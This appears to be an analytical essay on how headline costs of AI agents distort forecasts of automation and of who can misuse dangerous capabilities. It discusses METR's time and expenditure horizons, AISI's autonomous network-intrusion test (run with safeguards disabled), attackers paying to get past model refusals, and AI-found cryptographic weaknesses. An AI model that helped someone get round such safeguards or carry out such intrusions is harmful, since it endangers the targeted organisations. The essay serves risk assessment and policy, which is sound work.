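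Competition between providers also explains some of the fall, and profit margins can shrink only so far. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of how AI might speed up its own development, uses this estimate as an input, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. If the full cost is ten times the headline figure, that interval alone gives a delay of 1.2 to 5.3 years.

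A cheap model that matches an older model's benchmark score may also do worse than that model on a long project. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that models as capable as the state of the art 2 to 12 months earlier now cost about 20% as much per token as a leading model. OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna beat the previous quarter's leading model on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. But it was much worse at recalling information from long texts, which an agent must do for days in a project like Bun. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

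### The price of the newest ability

The cost of reaching any given score falls, but the cost of reaching the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best-performing model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In their example of how both can happen, the price of computing an answer falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

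Carlini's compiler shows why forecasters have to separate these trends. Its model usage cost just under $20,000 in February 2026. If the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, model usage for the same compiler should cost $2,000 to $4,000 by February 2027. If the cost of the newest ability keeps growing at the rate in the benchmark data, a project at the limit of what agents can do in 2027 would cost $60,000 to $360,000. A forecaster who looks only at new showcases could conclude that AI work is getting more expensive, even though every old showcase is getting cheaper to repeat.

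The same pattern appears among models available at the same time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the cheapest of three good-value models cost about $0.35 per task and passed 15% of tasks. The second cost $1.15 and passed 35%, and the third cost $1.90 and passed 40%. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $2.30, $3.30 and $4.75 per success. Moving from the second model to the third costs $0.75 more per task and adds one success per twenty tasks, so each extra success costs $15.

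Some apparent progress therefore comes from spending more. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as overall scores. The gap was much smaller for software and mathematics, where overall scores improved 12% and 14% faster, respectively, than scores at a constant cost. A software forecast that ignores rising spending may overestimate the pace of progress only slightly, though this again rests on few data points.

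Total spending is an even worse measure of price. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Udinmwen mentions bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers, about ten times the median. The researchers are evidently giving agents far more work, since price increases could explain this growth only if the same work had become thousands of times more expensive within a year. This suggests that they find the agents worth the money.

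### Are agents' hourly costs rising?

METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, have doubled every few months. If longer horizons depend on spending more and more per hour of work, the tasks will become possible well before they become affordable. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that this may be happening.

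METR had published a chart of the time horizon each model reached as its spending limit per task rose. Ord divided the spending limit by the time horizon to get an hourly cost. An agent that needed a $20 limit to reach a two-hour horizon would cost $10 an hour, where the hours are those a person would need for the task. Ord read off this cost at two points on each model's curve:

- the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest
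- the "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only about 1%

At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near their longest horizons. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13, GPT-5's rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour ones, and that of OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour at both points. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that real use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

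Ord also cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of o1, an expensive older one. The newer models' curves might therefore be several times too high, and they account for much of the upward trend.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, it selected tasks that the model had completed and whose length was close to the model's time horizon. It then estimated the cost of each run from its token count and divided that by what a person would have cost to get the task's cost ratio. For recent models, the ratio was typically about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

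The two methods give such different answers because a spending limit can be far higher than the typical cost of a task. An agent extends its time horizon partly by completing a few expensive tasks that are much longer than the horizon. The limit has to be high enough to pay for these, although most tasks cost far less. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on each one-to-two-hour task it completed, but Ord's method required a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by about 1.6 hours. By the reply's estimate, this overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

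The reply also reports an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for a fixed share of what a human would cost. This horizon doubled about every three months with or without a spending limit, even when the limit was 1/32 of the human cost. If agents needed ever higher spending to progress, a tight limit should have slowed the trend.

The reply has better evidence about what a successful run costs. Ord's figures are closer to what someone would have to budget to reach a model's full time horizon without knowing which tasks will be expensive. Even if Ord's worst figure were right, it would not imply a long delay in automation. At $350 an hour and a success rate of one half, o3 would cost about $700 per successful hour, or six times as much as the engineer. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, o3's cost would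 match the engineer's in 9 to 13 months. Epoch AI makes a similar point in response to Ord, noting that a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year.

### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% figure covers only successful runs. The reply defends this by arguing that a company can set a low spending limit, lose little on failures and still get most of the successes. Including failures noticeably raised the typical cost per run for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily before failing, but hardly changed it for most other models. Even with failures included, the average cost per run is not the cost per success, which adds the money spent on failed runs to the cost of the successful ones. At the 50% time horizon, that means adding the cost of one failed run, on average, to each success.

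An engineer paid $120 an hour costs $240 for a two-hour task, and a successful run at 3% of that costs about $7. The table adds the cost of failed runs and of a half-hour review of each attempt.

| What the calculation includes | Cost per success | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| The successful run only | $7 | 3% |
| One failure that costs the same | $14 | 6% |
| One failure that costs the same, and both reviews | $134 | 56% |
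| One failure that costs ten times as much, and both reviews | $199 | 83% |

The agent is still cheaper in every row, but its cost has risen from a thirtieth of the engineer's to about half or more. If each review took an hour, the agent would cost more than the engineer. Neither Ord nor the reply includes the cost of reviews, supervision, repairs or building the scaffold, so their dispute is only about model usage.

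Retrying may not work either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who tries the agent once and then gives failed tasks to the engineer would spend about $187 per task on average, or 78% of the human cost.

The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR mostly timed skilled contractors who didn't know the project, and says they probably took longer than professionals who do similar work every day. If a professional needed half the time, the 3% would become 6%, and a half-hour review would take up half of the hour the agent was supposed to save.

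### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that puts the costs of agents and people on one scale. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would make the same progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. The measure suits problems where progress is gradual and easy to score, such as making a program run faster.

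Suppose people improve a program by 0.4% for every $1,000 they spend. An agent improves it by 1% for the first $1,000 but only 0.1% for each $1,000 after that, because it has used up the kinds of improvement it can find. After $3,000, both have improved the program by 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. Running the agent a second time would not help much, because it would mostly find the same improvements.

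However, the horizon isn't the best amount to spend on the agent. With $3,000 available, a company should spend $1,000 on the agent and $2,000 on people, for a total gain of 1.8%. METR also suggests measuring how much the agent saves before it makes sense to switch to people. In the example, the agent achieves the first 1% for $1,000, which would have cost $2,500 in human work, so it saves $1,500.

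Forecasters can learn more from this measure than from a single cheap success because it shows how far an agent's advantage extends as spending grows. If agents improve so much that people can't catch up at any budget, the curves no longer cross and the measure stops working. In METR's view, an agent with that advantage across all of frontier AI research would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

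### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. By April 2026, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March. Each agent had 32 powerful GPUs for its experiments.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. After a correction to the AI's estimates, both methods suggested that a 1% speedup takes very roughly 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This figure includes work on failed ideas, which took up most of the contestants' time.

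The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in training time and vanished when METR ran their programs again. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real improvements of about 1.5% and about 1%, respectively.

The contest's maintainer then judged which improvements were good enough to merge into the project. About 70% of the two models' ideas qualified, though most of what the agents tried was minor tuning. The mergeable ideas produced only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's usable speedup was therefore about 0.9%, which would cost $2,250 in human work. Letting it spend the full $10,000 would have cost more than four times as much.

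The horizons depend heavily on the human estimate. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if human work cost $1,000 per 1% speedup, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. This tenfold increase in human cost raises the horizon by a factor of 120 because the agent's progress slows so sharply that a small shift in the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The ranking of the two best models is also unreliable, since GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead at the lowest human cost.

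The estimate of human cost may also leave out some of the work. One contestant reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year in which he set 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that the two contestants reported for each of the six records METR asked about. If all six required that much background work, the human cost would be about $4,800 per 1% speedup, and agents would look considerably better by comparison. METR acknowledges that it has probably underestimated human effort for reasons like this.

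The starting record also affected the result, because it already included some AI-generated improvements, which left fewer easy gains for the agents. METR excluded earlier runs that started from a much older record because at least one model reused later improvements it remembered from training, which would have made agents look more capable than they are.

METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little to progress on this problem. That was true of the models it tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that they did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and several stronger models have appeared since. The test also excludes people working with agents, which is how most researchers use AI.

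METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) begins to fill that gap. In this pilot study, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. At $150 an hour, that would save $540 of human time, minus any increase in the model bill. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either saves over working without AI. But it does show that supervision hours for a fixed result can fall quickly, which would shorten the waits in the earlier table.

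### Forecasts adjusted for reliability

A forecast based on METR's time horizons usually gives the date when AI will complete tasks of a certain length half the time. Many users need better odds. If success falls with length along Ord's decay curve, described earlier, the longest task an agent completes with probability *q* is

*H* × log₂(1/*q*)

where *H* is its time horizon. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, that is about 2.6 hours at 80% reliability, 73 minutes at 90% and 7 minutes at 99%.

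Malo and colleagues find that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, agents would reach an 80% success rate on a given task 7 months after they reach 50%. Reaching 90% would take almost a year, and 99% about 2.2 years. How long a user has to wait depends on how they check the work. If a test suite catches every failure at almost no cost, a 50% success rate may be enough. If a missed failure is expensive, a forecaster should use the later dates.

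These delays are rough estimates. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability but says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure 99%. Its current tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR adds that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks are cleaner and need less background knowledge than most real work.

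Reliability can also change which model looks cheapest. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares the cost of one run with the cost of a task that a model solves in all three of its attempts:

| Model | Cost of one run | Tasks solved three times out of three | Cost per task solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
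| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |

Accounting for reliability reverses the cost ranking of the first three models. GLM 5 Turbo is far cheaper than all three with or without that adjustment, so a forecast based on the best-known models could also overstate the cost of reliable work.

The same adjustment can reverse a prediction about a whole industry. Some people expect companies to stop buying software and have agents build it instead. Malo and colleagues' formula for the cost of building includes checking the program, moving data to it, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures, as well as the initial work. Take a product that costs $250 a month, or $9,000 over three years, and suppose agents could build a replacement for $1,000. With invented but plausible figures for the rest, the comparison looks like this:

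| Cost of building | Over three years |
|---|---|
| Model usage | $1,000 |
| Checking that it works | $3,000 |
| Moving data and users | $1,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance at $150 a month | $5,400 |
| A 5% chance of a $20,000 failure | $1,000 |
| Total | $11,400 |

Going by the headline, building costs a ninth as much as buying, but its full cost is 27% higher. Even if model usage were free, building would still cost more, at $10,400. If agents also halved the cost of checking and maintenance, the total would drop to $7,200 and building would be cheaper. The forecast depends far more on checking and maintenance costs than on the price of tokens.

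The evidence so far is mixed. In one survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the same functions with coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment grew. Malo and colleagues describe their projections as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will switch.

### When the headline cost is too high

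An inflated headline cost makes the forecast date too late. If repeating the work costs a tenth of the headline figure, *k* is 0.1 and the delay is negative. AI then becomes cheaper than a person one year earlier than forecast if prices fall tenfold a year, or 2.1 years earlier if they fall threefold. The iPhone app comes close to this case, since a better scaffold might have cut its model bill by a factor of ten.

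Research tests can be wasteful for good reasons. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents keep working until they stop improving, and often well past that point. This is why Ord couldn't use METR's total spending. In the NanoGPT test, GPU experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many more experiments than they needed.

Removing this waste would make the agents' gains cheaper, but it would hardly change the expenditure horizon. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% in total, which would cost $3,750 in human work. Unless it found more improvements, its horizon could not exceed that amount even if the agent were free. A forecaster should therefore distinguish scaffold changes that only lower costs from those that also allow new results. Halving the number of experiments makes the same result cheaper, while better memory or tools may also allow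 new results, as with the adapted scaffold on ARC-AGI-3.

A headline cost that includes waste and omits supervision can make a forecast of automation too late for some workers and too early for others. Suppose a publisher reports $1,000 of model usage for a task. Of that, $900 was waste that nobody would repeat, but the figure leaves out $300 of supervision that everyone would need, so repeating the task costs $400. If model prices fall threefold a year, a forecaster who uses the headline cost will expect AI to undercut a $500 worker in about eight months, although it already does. The same forecaster will expect AI to undercut a $200 worker in about a year and a half, although the supervision alone costs $300.

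## How wrong costs distort estimates of who can use dangerous capabilities

To estimate who could soon misuse an AI capability, an analyst compares its cost with what a criminal, a gang or a government can spend. The relevant costs differ from those in a forecast of automation, which compares the cost of AI work with a worker's wage. A company has to pay for reviews and repairs before it can use an agent's work, but someone who wants to do damage can often skip them. The full cost to a business can therefore overstate what an attacker would have to spend, while the headline cost can still understate it.

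### How an ability spreads

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few who can first afford it to many others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe it with a simple model of training costs. How well an AI model performs depends on how much its developer spends on computing power and how efficiently that money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms raise this efficiency over time, with two effects:

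- The access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well.

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If an ability appears only above a certain level of performance, a large developer reaches that level first, then a smaller company and eventually an individual. By then the large developer has newer abilities that the other two can't afford.

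Dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at a few large companies, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want those companies to use that time to test their models, share what they learn with governments and build defences with models stronger than the attackers'. They expect this to work less well in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology.

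But few misusers will train a model themselves. Pilz and colleagues list other routes: renting a model from its developer, downloading one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, or stealing one. A developer can monitor or refuse a customer who rents, but can't take back published weights. In each case the misuser avoids the cost of training and pays mainly to run the model, which is the cost that showcases report. Scaffolds spread even more easily because they are ordinary software, so a misuser may be able to repeat a demonstration that took months of engineering just by downloading what was built.

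### Which hidden costs slow a misuser

| Cost | What a business pays | What a misuser pays |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Its own scaffold, tests and trial runs | Almost nothing if a working scaffold is public |
| Supervision and expertise | Staff who know the work | The same, but skilled people may refuse to help |
| Failed attempts | Every attempt until a particular job succeeds | Every attempt, but any of many targets may do |
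| Checking | Tests or experts | Often nothing, because an attack either works or doesn't |
| Repair | Whatever makes the result fit to use | Usually nothing, and victims pay for the damage |
| Access to a model | List price | List price plus the cost of getting past safeguards, or the price of running a weaker open model |
| Getting caught | Nothing | Lost accounts, alerted defenders, perhaps prison |

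These differences can change the total in either direction. In the invented example from the first section, a business pays $21,400 for its first result. A misuser who copies the scaffold and skips the checking and repair pays $150 per attempt ($50 for the model and $100 for supervision), or an average of $600 per success if one attempt in four succeeds. With a later model that needs no supervision, the cost falls to $200, about a hundredth of what the business paid. But if the misuser must also spend $5,000 to get a capable model to cooperate, the total is $5,200, about a hundred times the $50 headline cost.

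The need to build a scaffold protects people only until somebody publishes one that works. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers already use AI frameworks that security teams designed to test their own defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says these frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones, have cut attackers' costs. Even someone who has to build a scaffold can spread the cost over many victims, much as a spammer could spread the cost of setting up the App Store experiment over many apps.

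Expertise is probably a stronger barrier, though it is weakening. The NCSC says that the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. This suggests the frameworks have mainly let people who could already attack do so faster and more cheaply. An unskilled person needs a model that can also choose a target, recover from errors and recognise success. Each improvement in autonomy that reduces what a company spends on supervision also lowers this barrier.

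A low success rate also limits misuse less than it limits business use. A company whose agent succeeds 1% of the time will probably give up on it. But if a thousand people each make one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Repeated attempts are less useful against a target that the model can never break into, as with the unsolved Erdős problems, but an attacker who doesn't care which target they break into can try another.

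Some misusers have to check their agents' work thoroughly. If a government wants to stay hidden inside a network for months, one clumsy step could reveal the whole operation. According to Martin, activity from current frameworks is noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may emphasize stealth more. For now, a spy agency's costs may be closer to a business's than a vandal's are.

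### A median of $168 to break into a test network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures for the cost of a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked three OpenAI models to break into it without human help. In earlier tests AISI had left a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

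| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run was unusually good, so the median cost is a better guide. All twelve runs succeeded, so failed attempts add nothing to it. That result makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, so even on a cautious estimate, model usage would cost about $215 per success.

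These prices apply only under the test's conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
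- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

A real attacker would have to pay for some of what the test supplied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent chance of refusal, an attacker would need about 12 tries per answer with Astra and between two and three with Sol. An analyst can't turn these figures into a price, though, because an attack takes many steps, OpenAI may close the account partway through, and a method that gets past the safeguards once may work again.

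Defenders would also lower the success rate, but the test can't measure by how much. If active defenders and a worse starting point cut it to one in fifty, and every failure cost as much as a success, model usage would cost $8,400 per success. That is too much for a casual vandal, but an organised gang could easily afford it. The gang might worry more about being exposed during the 49 failed attempts than about the money.

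The test could also make attacks look too expensive. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The median cost fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker also wouldn't have to pay for the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the network.

AISI's costs for different tests aren't comparable. In May, ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's difficult challenges in about ten minutes for $1.73. That price covered one successful run on a single self-contained puzzle, so the December figure for breaking into networks, about a hundred times higher, doesn't mean that such attacks became more expensive.

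### HAWK and the cost of finding a weakness

Attacks on cryptography have a different pattern of costs, because a weakness can be expensive to find but is cheap to use afterwards. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would become a US standard for resisting quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage.

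The researcher's time was a small part of the cost. Anthropic says the researcher worked with Claude over a week, which would cost about $4,000 at $100 an hour. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. This is evidence that money spent on a model can replace specialist knowledge. It doesn't show that someone with no technical background could have done the same, or would have known which scheme to examine.

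Checking was also cheap, because the attack runs entirely on a computer and anyone can see whether it works. A second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, also cost about $100,000, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $32,000. A misuser would seldom have to pay for such checking. The AES attack needs far too much data for anyone to carry out, and a misuser with a practical attack could confirm that it works by using it.

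*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The post calls this particularly concerning because it makes such work suitable for AI. Other schemes may have weaknesses that survive only because nobody has spent enough time looking. But the two published attacks are the strongest Anthropic had found, and some of its other searches produced improvements of less than tenfold, so the average $100,000 search probably achieves less than those two did.

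No product used HAWK, so the $100,000 didn't buy access to any real system, and the scheme's larger keys remain impractical to attack. For a small version, the method cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published the method with demonstration code, so others can use it without rediscovering it. According to the blog, the code runs in a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers provided as a challenge. If someone found a similar flaw in a scheme already in use and kept it secret, the cost of finding it would limit who else could attack the scheme, but only until the method leaked.

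### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it argued that defenders needed time to secure important software before similar models became widely available. That argument makes sense only if cheaper models can't already do the same work. The batch cost of just under $20,000 for the OpenBSD search doesn't show whether they can, because it includes no comparison with other models.

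Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, tested small models with public weights on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models recovered much of the same analysis. Tunguz writes in *The jagged frontier of AI security* that all eight models AISLE tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

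However, AISLE had already selected the relevant code. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, says that the models also received a description of the flaw to look for and other hints. Because of the selection, the models did not have to work out where to look or whether there was anything to find, which is what makes searching expensive. Mythos Preview had to work out both, which largely explains its hundreds of fruitless runs over OpenBSD.

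False alarms are another hidden cost. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections in 18 cases with a flaw, but 12 false alarms in 18 cases without one. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model with those rates would report all ten flaws and about 6,660 false alarms. If an expert paid $100 an hour took two hours to check each report, this would cost about $133,000 per real flaw. If only 1% of the sound sections set off false alarms, it would cost about $2,200. Eighteen cases are too few to establish the false alarm rate. Tunguz says that in a separate AISLE test, small open models gave fewer false alarms than most leading models, but that test included no Anthropic model later than Opus 4.5, so it can't show how Mythos Preview would have done.

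AISLE then tried to answer the objection about selected code with a simple scaffold, described in *System Over Model*, that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. The scaffold detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a very small model, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort's post *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the company's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its search. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that a good system matters more than an expensive model, but outside confirmation makes the new findings hard to dismiss. AISLE also released the scaffold for free, so the next user's setup cost is close to zero.

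Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it, which people in the dispute often confuse. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Part of the confusion came from comparisons that used an early version of the model, which was much closer to GPT-5.5 than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

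This evidence suggests that each side is right about a different user. Small models may be good enough for an expert who can sort the false alarms and build an attack without help. Another comment in the same thread argues that, for someone without those skills, the models' output would need a lot of skilled human work before it was useful. A model that can exploit a flaw also largely checks its own findings, since a working attack proves the flaw is real. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore probably did more to slow unskilled attackers than skilled ones. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers AISLE's work and a second replication, and says both reports predict that the gap in exploitation will close.

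### What a spending limit hides

Governments and companies often learn about dangerous abilities from tests that limit how many tokens a model can use. If the limit is low, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. On an exam of expert questions, for example, testers typically allow 64,000 tokens, while this study allowed 5 million.

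The models could also summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and submit answers repeatedly. Some were told whether each answer was right. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A fixed low budget can therefore understate progress by more with each new generation of models.

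The tests that showed whether an answer was right may be the more realistic ones for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked. An office worker whose report hasn't been checked doesn't get that feedback.

A token or spending limit that seems generous in a test may be trivial to an attacker. At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, with 90% of the input cached, 5 million input tokens cost about $10, and 100 million, the limit in AISI's older network test (one of the seven benchmarks), cost $190. On Zero Energy, a spending limit of $168 would have stopped about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs and at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. A tester with a limit of $20 might have seen only failures and concluded that the models lacked the ability.

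McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of budgets. High-budget results show what a government or a rich criminal group could do, while low-budget results show what someone with little money could do. They cite Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who add that if success is still rising at the highest budget tested, the test has measured only part of what the model can achieve. High-budget results also give an early view of what poorer users will be able to do as prices fall.

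More tokens don't always help, however. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a cybersecurity benchmark, but this didn't necessarily mean that the limit was too low. The researchers worked out how many tasks the model would have solved under various smaller limits, and the results suggested that it was using its tokens unproductively. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could build cheap tools for large workloads, with a limit of 5 million tokens. Some agents improved substantially without the limit, but in 39 of 60 runs the agent had stopped before reaching it. One stopped with almost all of its tokens left, after handling 49 items out of millions.

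A tester can tell these cases apart by raising the limit for at least a sample of the failed runs. It is still unclear which case applies to GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, since AISI says more time, more tokens or different instructions might have led to success.

### Alarm and late warning

A wrong cost can make a warning too early or too late. Take a project that costs $100,000 in model usage, as the HAWK attack did, and a group that can spend $5,000. If the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, the group's wait depends on what repeating the work would really take:

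| Cost of repeating the work today | Wait if model usage gets 5 times cheaper a year | Wait if it gets 10 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of model usage | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| $10,000 of model usage, with a copied scaffold and less waste | 5 months | 4 months |
| $10,000 of model usage and $4,000 of expert help | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| $10,000 of model usage and $5,000 or more of expert help | Never | Never |

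An official who relied on the $100,000 figure would expect at least a year to prepare, but would have only a few months according to the second row. An official who knew about the cheaper scaffold but forgot to count the expert would warn up to a year too early, or would warn about a group that could never afford the work, again assuming that the expert's share stays the same.

Sceptics worry more about false alarms. In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, an expert suspects hype and complains that the test conditions and the role people played weren't clear. Both are worth asking about when a report gives a headline cost. If officials treat $168 as the price of hacking any company, they may restrict useful models for little benefit, and people may ignore the next warning. Responding to a charge of alarmism in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities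 been overstated?*, Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated those capabilities at 50/50.

Others think a late warning is the greater danger. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges governments to treat the trend as an urgent national security risk. After AISI's December results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If a company needs a year to replace vulnerable software, even an accurate warning is too late if it arrives four months before attackers can afford the ability.

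Reports of real attacks partly support both sides. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The sceptics were right that a striking demonstration in April didn't lead to an immediate wave of attacks, but seven months is little time for a government or large company to replace old systems.

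The NCSC's description of those attacks also shows that someone who tracks only the cost of leading models can miss a drop in the cost of attacks. The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to freely available frameworks and cheap models, and says that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new.

Restricting a leading model achieves little if a cheap model and a free scaffold can do the same work, so the case for restriction depends heavily on the cost estimate. Fixing known weaknesses is worthwhile whether the next attack costs $168 or $100,000. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.
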